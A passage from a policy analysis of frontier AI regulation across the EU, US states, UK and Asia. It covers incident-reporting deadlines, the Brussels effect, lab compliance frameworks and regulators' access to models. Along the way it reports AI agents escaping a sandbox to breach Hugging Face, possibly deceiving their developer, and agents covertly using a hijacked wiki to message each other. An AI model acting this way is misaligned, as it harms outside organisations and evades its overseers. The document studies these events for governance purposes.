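The public record of who told the authorities, and when, is incomplete. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement when it noticed suspicious activity. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office. An OpenAI spokesperson also said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. Anthropic said it had promptly notified the three organisations, but Xinhua's account of its statement does not mention a regulator. By 1 August the European Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

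### One incident on several clocks

OpenAI knew of its models' role by 21 July at the latest. If every law had applied and the incident had counted under each, the deadlines from that date would have been:

| Law | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act (not yet in force) | 72 hours | 24 July |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 26 July |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 5 August |
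| Korea AI Basic Act | None stated | None |

Under the Code, a lab has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A lab that hasn't signed the Code only has to meet the Act's own standard of reporting "without undue delay".

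The reporting periods also start at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a lab could not delay it by putting off a formal conclusion. The Code's starts when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved. For Anthropic's incidents, none of these periods would have started until somebody reread the transcripts.

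The American deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which California and New York define in the same words. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

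Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably does not qualify. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every means available to finish the task, and they did limited damage. If Arnold and Llerena are right, lowering the compute threshold, as Anthropic recommends, would not by itself have made the incident reportable. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, because its models apparently mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

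In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covered the tests. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers contest the Act's reach. The exemption for research before a model goes on the market could matter, because OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released. For Anthropic, the answer may differ between the internal research model and the two named Claude models, depending on whether those two were already on the European market during the tests.

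The Commission continued its inquiries in October by sending both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument has some force because a test that lets a model attack another company has consequences outside the laboratory.

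The Code's fixed reporting deadlines may not cover every incident. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, which would not disclose the date. Since the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, none of the fixed deadlines clearly applied. Without the filing date, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

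### Paperwork and overlapping duties

Critics can fairly object that several parallel regimes produce documents instead of safety. For one new model, a lab may have to publish a transparency report, write a longer confidential report for Brussels and send results to Seoul, in addition to the quarterly summaries for two American states. Safety staff may have to write much of this when they could be testing the model.

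The authorities may not learn much either. California's incident form requires little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It does not require any of the information that Arnold and Llerena say an investigator of the Hugging Face breach would want, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as a foundational but limited regime, and questions whether rules centred on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk. The EU asks for more detail, but its enforcement unit had 36 people when its new powers took effect in August, according to The Next Web.

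One argument for overlapping laws is that one regulator may catch what another misses, and the July incidents give it some support. American state law arguably did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, but the Commission questioned both companies about their incidents. State law may also cover what European law misses. A lab might argue that European law does not apply to a model it never releases, but California and New York still require summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such a model internally. California and the EU protect whistleblowers, but New York's final law does not.

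Having several laws cover the same safety policy helps only where the laws differ. New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident but set a shorter deadline, so some reports will arrive sooner, but they won't cover any new kind of event. All four laws also depend heavily on the lab to notice what its models have done, so a fifth law of the same design would not have uncovered the German wiki any sooner.

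Public incident reports also matter because other labs can learn from them. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had publicly described its own, and Anthropic then suspended all hacking tests that might reach the internet. A confidential filing in California would not have had that effect, because the state exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. No American law clearly required OpenAI's public disclosure, which led to the clearest safety gain from the July incidents.

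Governments also have limited access to what labs tell other governments. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can share confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it. But a South Korean or Indian ministry has no right to see what a lab has told EU or California authorities, even when the same model is used in its own country.

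## Whether a lab keeps one safety standard or several

When one country's rule is stricter than the rest, a lab can follow it everywhere, keep a separate version for that country, or stay out of the market. OpenAI took two of these options in Italy in 2023, first blocking ChatGPT and then restoring it with an age check for Italian users. People in other countries benefit mainly when the lab follows the strict rule everywhere, and cost largely determines whether it does.

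### Comparing the costs

Suppose the EU adopts a new rule and a lab is deciding how to respond. Four amounts matter:

- C, the cost of meeting the rule in the EU;
- W, the extra cost of applying it to the rest of the world, including sales lost to less restricted rivals;
- D, the extra cost of keeping a second, looser version for everyone else;
- P, the profit the lab would give up by staying out of the EU.

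A single standard costs C + W, two versions cost C + D, and staying out of the EU costs P. A lab that stays in the EU pays C either way, so it applies the rule everywhere if W is smaller than D. A lab stays out if P is smaller than both C + W and C + D. The table shows these costs for three rules, using invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

| Rule | C | W | D | One standard (C + W) | Two versions (C + D) | Stay out (P) |
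|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security for model weights | 40 | 10 | 300 | **50** | 340 | 500 |
| Age check for users | 10 | 150 | 5 | 160 | **15** | 500 |
| Privacy limits on a new image feature | 30 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 35 | **20** |

It is cheapest for the lab to follow the security rule everywhere. A thief could steal a less protected copy of the same weights kept outside Europe, so a looser standard there would require training a different model, which is expensive. An age check is easy to switch on for European users alone, and a worldwide check would drive customers away. The image feature earns so little in the EU that the lab does better not to offer it there. Few labs would leave the whole European market over one rule, but withholding a single new feature can cost little.

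A lab could also stay and ignore the rule, risking a fine of up to $600 million under the AI Act if its turnover is $20 billion. Spending $50 million on security would then be worthwhile if the chance of the full fine were above one in twelve. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which would also put some or all of P at risk.

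### The Brussels effect

In a 2012 paper and later a book, the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect". Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in places that do not require them to, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. According to a study they cite, 58% of popular websites gave Americans the GDPR's rights to delete their data and to take it elsewhere, and several countries passed similar laws.

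The cost comparison above is a simplified version of theirs. Under D they also count the work of telling European customers from others and of documenting two products. They name five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely, which frontier models meet to different degrees:

- The EU market has to be large, and multinational companies have to supply it. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at 15% or more of the world AI market, and the main frontier labs sell worldwide.
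- EU rules have to be stricter than others in at least some respect. They are stricter on outside testing, though California and New York require labs to publish more.
- The EU needs the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them. Its small enforcement unit looks like a weak point.
- Customers must not leave when a rule makes the product dearer or worse. Few will notice better security, but they do notice when a model refuses to answer.
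- Keeping two versions has to cost more than keeping one.

The last condition depends largely on when in a model's development the two versions have to diverge, or "fork". If a rule affects the training data or the basic design, the lab has to fork early and pay for two models. If the lab can comply with a filter, later fine-tuning or an on-screen notice, it can fork late and cheaply. Siegmann and Anderljung's example of a late fork is Tesla, which used a software update to reduce its cars' driver-assistance functions only in Europe.

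This suggests that rules on training and security will tend to spread, because a lab trains a model once and serves the same weights everywhere. Rules on filters, features and availability will tend to apply only in the country that made them. Rules that require tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to the first group, because once a lab has tested a model for EU regulators, the results apply in every other country. The lab could still run its biological weapons classifiers only in Europe, but this would be pointless, since an attacker could use the model from somewhere else and the harm could cross borders.

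### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. It listed no Chinese developers.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that companies signing the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

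Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reports that the company considered the Code too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". Meta's products remained available in Europe, and the company is still subject to the AI Act, because non-signatories must prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But the refusal makes it harder for outsiders to tell which European standards Meta applies.

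xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In the statement that The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, xAI said this part of the Code promoted AI safety, but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The safety chapter seems to have influenced the company's general policy. In December 2025, xAI (2025) presented its safety framework as complying with California's SB 53. By June 2026, xAI (2026) was using terms in it that a footnote traces to the EU chapter. Shared vocabulary is modest evidence of a Brussels effect, because a company can adopt a regulator's words without changing its tests. The copyright and transparency chapters did not win xAI over, even for Europe.

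It is hard to tell what the Code changed at companies that signed all of it. When Anthropic explained its decision to sign, it said the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A practice that began at a US lab before Europe required it is not an example of European rules spreading abroad, although a lab may now find it harder to drop. Better evidence of that spread would be a provision in a lab's worldwide policy that European law requires and the lab had not previously chosen to include.

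### Separate documents for the law

A lab's safety standards could differ between jurisdictions on at least one risk, harmful manipulation. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists it among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address in the EU, but SB 53 does not include it in its definition of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic keeps two safety documents, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework that serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) lists the risks the compliance framework covered as cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework, which it applies to its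 "frontier models" without limiting it to those it sells in Europe. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for manipulation. Anthropic most likely added manipulation to the company-wide framework because of a European requirement.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also lists harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has therefore added the European category to its policy for all its most capable models, but has so far given it little content.

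Other parts of OpenAI's framework treat the EU and California differently. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold. It makes no such promise for models that only Californian law covers. But OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high until it has added safeguards, and it does not limit this commitment to Europe. This is roughly what we would expect from the cost comparison, because a lab can easily write a report for one regulator but would gain little from judging the same weights safe in one place and unsafe in another.

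By contrast, Meta refused the Code, and its public framework shows less sign of the European list. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, but does not list manipulation. Meta may deal with that risk in documents it has not published.

A lab that keeps a legal document beside its voluntary policy may come to treat the legal minimum as its real standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't intend this. OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and Anthropic says much the same of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But each company can now weaken its voluntary document while still complying with the legal one, so an outsider who wants to know whether a lab has lowered its standards has to follow both.

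Labs do not always comply even with duties that clearly apply to them. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each model. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, found that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may not need a second summary if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. Readers everywhere can use a published summary, so this European rule also benefits people outside Europe without extra work by the lab.

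### Models that arrived late or not at all

The best evidence on withheld models is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which GovAI published in June 2026. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

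The researchers used public sources to find the most likely cause of each delay. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

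Companies give a somewhat different account. Besides data protection, they cite the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms (Euronews, 2026). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act in 2024 for withholding some iPhone features, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Apple's features were outside GovAI's data, so both accounts could be accurate. Still, a company that wants a law changed has a motive to blame it for a delay.

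A strict rule can lead a lab to withhold one product from a market while still releasing a similar one. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* reports that in 2024 Meta withheld a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) but still planned to offer a text-only version of Llama 3, its largest model at the time. Meta had also paused its plans to train on data from users in Europe and the UK. It did not have to stop using other people's data, because the privacy authorities' objection concerned Europeans. A rule on training therefore does not always spread to other regions. If it protects only certain people's data, a lab can leave that data out and train as before on everyone else's.

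Anthropic let European developers build on Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model by one index, from the same day as American developers. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app, but that delay would have given Europe little protection if the model had been dangerous.

American AI companies sometimes launch at home first because of foreign law, but they also do so because their staff, languages and computing power are ready there. OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and UK in January 2025, and a commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed regulation. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States first in September 2026, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions no legal reason.

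Delays have become rarer. GovAI's researchers found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, although labs offered some specialised models only to selected organisations. They suggest this is because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models and labs had built better compliance teams.

### What OpenAI will change for a country

Labs also adapt their models because governments ask them to, even when no law requires it. OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that how far OpenAI would customise it was an important question for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

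OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows local versions of the company's AI to use a country's languages and accents, respect its laws, and reflect its culture. In Estonia, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum.

OpenAI applies some limits to its models wherever they are deployed. It will not allow the models to enable severe harms such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out uses that manipulate or exclude people on a large scale, or that erode their participation in civic life.

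OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it must tell users in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify added information.

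A government might ask OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from discussing corruption allegations against a minister, even though the country's newspapers may lawfully print them. OpenAI should refuse, because it allows omissions only when the law requires them, and this omission would change the balance of facts.

The government could then pass a law against repeating the allegations. OpenAI could argue that it may remove them as long as it tells users. But its answers would still give a less balanced picture of the minister, and OpenAI does not say which of its two principles would take priority. If the law suppressed political debate widely enough, complying might also cross the limit on eroding civic participation. The notice would still help users, because those who read that the law has removed something about a minister can look for it elsewhere. A determined government would therefore ban the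 notice too. OpenAI would then have to break the law, break its promise to tell users, or withdraw the product.

A reported project in the United Arab Emirates may test these limits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026), OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT that speaks the local dialect and restricts content in line with Emirati law. eWeek cites the news site Semafor, which quoted a person involved who said one goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI planned to keep offering the standard ChatGPT there too.

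If that description is accurate, the project conflicts with OpenAI's promise to preserve the balance of facts. The description comes from one unnamed source, though, and the finished product may be different. A political line is also harder to disclose than a deletion, because a model trained to favor one side may not omit anything specific that a notice could identify. OpenAI was reportedly adapting an existing model through further training. It is unclear who would operate the product. If G42 offered it under its own name, OpenAI's promises about consumer products might not apply, leaving only the broader limits.

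OpenAI can produce a local version by further training an existing model, so cost does little to protect users. The limits on political content therefore depend on OpenAI's willingness to lose a customer. Each local version may also behave differently under attack, so the lab would need to repeat at least some of its safety tests on each one.

### Whether competition between governments raises standards

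Optimists expect strict jurisdictions to lead others to tighten their rules. A company that already complies with a strict rule may lobby for it elsewhere so that its rivals bear the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung describe this as one way a de facto effect becomes a de jure one. Anthropic fits this pattern, since it endorsed SB 53 and then called for a federal law with similar requirements, partly so that labs could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition grew. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that governments and companies are converging on the broad outline of frontier AI rules but still disagree on definitions and scope.

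Pessimists expect governments to compete for investment and early access by asking less of labs. The UK's fear of losing access to the best models if it passed its own AI law fits this view. In January 2026 the law firm Lewis Silkin predicted in *AI report card update!* that a "Washington effect" would endure, apparently meaning that American reluctance to regulate would influence other countries. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Becoming Ungovernable*, a commentary from March 2026, argues that European leaders have come to see regulation as a burden rather than a form of leadership.

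Because of that postponement, companies do not yet have to comply with the rules for high-risk systems, where Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident of a Brussels effect. The first signs of one have appeared in general-purpose models, where they thought it was possible but less certain.

The evidence does not support a simple race to the bottom for the most capable models. The EU kept its rules for them and began enforcing those rules on schedule in August 2026. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Washington shifted in May towards compulsory evaluation of frontier models, after opposing regulation for eighteen months. Both governments now wanted closer scrutiny of the strongest systems, though they had started from opposite positions. Fear of what those systems can do probably explains this better than competition between jurisdictions.

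A government can also compete for early releases without lowering its standards. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet fewer releases came late to the UK than to the EU. GovAI's researchers attribute the difference to the EU enforcing its law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to language models. The EU could issue guidance faster without changing the protections.

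## How foreign regulators and safety institutes get access to models

Regulators learn most of what they know about a frontier model from the company that built it. To check the company's account, they have to test the model themselves, preferably before release. Outside the United States, most governments that want access for testing have sought it through voluntary written agreements with labs. The EU has also passed a law that lets its officials demand access.

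### The British institute

Britain has been seeking access to models for longer than any other country. At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test new models before release, and the British government founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute to run such tests. By the following year, a parliamentary committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute could not get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted the government to name the models tested, summarise the findings and say whether developers had changed anything as a result.

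The institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). But the government has been unwilling to say which ones. When an MP asked in January whether the institute had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing.

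Some results become public. In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), completed their first joint test of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic cites the test as an example of how such bodies can work together. The American testers found that jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The public learned of this weakness only when the joint report came out, about a month after Anthropic released the model.

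Voluntary access failed in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI, the article reports. Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House asked both companies not to give British testers their new models until American authorities had tested them.

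A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The companies did not object. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Anthropic then limited the institute's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

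The US government dropped the request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). In December the Foreign Office told Parliament that the testing was continuing (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). While the hold lasted, though, Britain had no legal means of ending it.

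In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of a legal power to demand access and the lack of a power to stop a release.

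A British statute might not have prevented the September hold, because most leading models come from American and Chinese companies largely beyond the reach of British law. But the White House had only made a request, so if British law had required access, the labs could at least have cited that duty when they answered.

### Anthropic's four memoranda

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic signed memoranda with partners in Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The table is based on the company's announcements, the Australian Government's summary of its agreement, and Constantin's report from Singapore.

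| Partner | Signed or announced | Anthropic's local office | Safety work | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | October 2025 | Opened the same week | Evaluation methods; watching trends in the field | None mentioned |
| Australian government | 31 March 2026 | Not yet open | Sharing findings on capabilities and risks; joint evaluations; research | Economic data, skills, data centres, public service |
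| Korean science ministry | June 2026 | Opened at the same time | Testing in Korean; exchanging information on cyber threats | AI in the public sector |
| Singapore government | October 2026 | Opened at the same time | Exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response | Adoption of AI, skills, economic data |

Australia got the broadest promise on safety. Anthropic said the agreement mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, which it described as involving early access and the sharing of technical information. Its earlier announcement in Tokyo had mentioned only evaluation methods and trends, so either the Japanese cooperation had since grown or the later description was imprecise.

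The Australian government calls its agreement with Anthropic "high-level" and "non-legally-binding", which is normal for a memorandum. If Anthropic missed a joint evaluation, Australia could complain or cooperate less, but it could not sue. Anthropic's announcements also omit the details that would matter most in a dispute: how long before release an institute receives a model, whether it can test the model without safeguards, who may publish the results, and what happens if the institute thinks the model is unsafe.

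None of the four partners appears to have published a test of a Claude model carried out under its memorandum. That means little for Singapore, whose agreement is less than two months old, but Japan has had more than a year to publish one.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is the memorandum it signed with the British government in July 2025. OpenAI promised to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute, and the memorandum also covered the use of AI in public services and investment in data centres. The memorandum is not legally binding either.

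These memoranda can be read cynically. Three of Anthropic's four coincided with an office opening, when a company wants publicity with government ministers. The documents often cover training schemes and data centres as well as safety, and a ministry that hopes for a data centre has a reason not to complain about a missing test. Anthropic can point to each memorandum as a sign of oversight without giving up any control over its releases.

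Voluntary agreements can still help a small institute. Without one, the Korean institute could test only what any customer can use, and it would have no engineer at the company to ask about odd results. Britain's access is also voluntary, and its testers found weaknesses in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic then fixed. Based on what Anthropic has disclosed, the Australian and Korean memoranda seem most likely to develop into similar arrangements, because they provide for tests. The Japanese and Singaporean memoranda mainly provide for discussion, though discussing testing standards can help an institute that is still developing its own.

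### What the EU can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to compel cooperation since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office can use in sequence, for example if it suspects that a lab's model is better at hacking than the lab reported.

To examine a lab's model, the European Commission would probably start by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require the lab to hand over its technical documentation, its report on the model and other evidence of compliance. A lab that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

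If the office cannot settle the question from the documents, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. It can also do this after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The office can appoint members of the panel to do the testing. The lab must give them access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model, or by other technical means. The office can also ask for source code.

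If the tests confirm the suspicion, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the lab to meet its legal duties, add safeguards or, in the worst case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the lab, which might offer to add a filter and repeat its hacking tests with better tools. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make that offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases, whereas the same promise in an Australian memorandum would not be binding.

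The Act does not cover research done before a model goes on the EU market, so a lab could argue that the AI Office has no right to evaluate a model not yet supplied there. The British institute has no legal powers, but it sometimes gets access to a model before the AI Office can demand it.

### The first requests

The Commission first used the new powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

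Christoph had suggested in May that the office might write to every signatory of the Code of Practice, to establish a routine and find gaps early, or might wait until something went wrong. It did a bit of both, sending out a broad set of questions after the July incidents. It sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but by early December it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or any measure under Article 93.

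It is too early to call this timid. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings.

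But the team enforcing the platform law was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. Five members of the European Parliament had already warned in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 36 people in the office's enforcement unit can send out 30 questionnaires fairly easily, but testing even a few of the models they cover would take much more work. Christoph notes that qualified outside evaluators are scarce too.

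### The EU's attempt to see Mythos

The EU's hardest case began in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was skilled at hacking. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. By July, this programme, Project Glasswing, had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The EU's own institutions had to ask for access because the AI Office could not yet compel companies to provide it.

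Talks between the European Commission and Anthropic made little progress at first. In early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). On 11 May a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the two sides had met four or five times but had not yet discussed possible access. He contrasted this with OpenAI, which he said was "proactively offering to give access" (Landauro, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*).

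OpenAI's offer covered a new model that could also find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission that the company had also begun contacting member states. He presented the offer as a way to defend Europe's institutions and infrastructure. It was also good marketing, because a rival was making the same customers wait.

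Some officials were less alarmed than the press. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were already repairing their systems with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday". Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, said the real issue was how to prepare for all such models, and urged governments to get the basics of security right. Sioli was more worried, because she expected other models to have the same abilities soon and to strain Europe's capacity to defend itself.

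In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos. According to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), a final decision would probably need further approval, so an agreement between Anthropic and the Commission might not have been enough to secure access.

The US government can cut off foreign institutions' access to American models. In June it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Mythos and Fable models. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA lost access, while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version. On 27 June, Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported a partial reopening for Americans. The government had lifted the restrictions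 by mid-July, after Anthropic made commitments to address the government's concerns.

The European Parliament's internal market committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes a session as much about Washington as about Anthropic. Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member, said the American restrictions showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had assumed. Kim van Sparrentak, also Dutch, asked how Anthropic would protect people in Europe and keep the model from being "weaponized for geopolitical gain".

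Greenberg said the company was working with the US government on a framework to give customers and governments elsewhere more predictability, and that it welcomed talks with the AI Office and ENISA. Van Sparrentak told Politico that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe". At the hearing, Sioli pointed to a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which includes a blueprint for organising access to such models and choosing the trusted users who get it.

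On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) adds that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after the model's release to selected partners.

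It is unclear what led to the access. In May, Regnier had said that once the AI Office had its powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, and it got access about five weeks after those powers began. A lab that expects a legal demand has good reason to agree before it arrives. But the American restrictions had also ended by then, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The EU had not announced a formal demand, so the case does not show whether Article 92 could compel an unwilling lab, or one whose government had forbidden it to comply.

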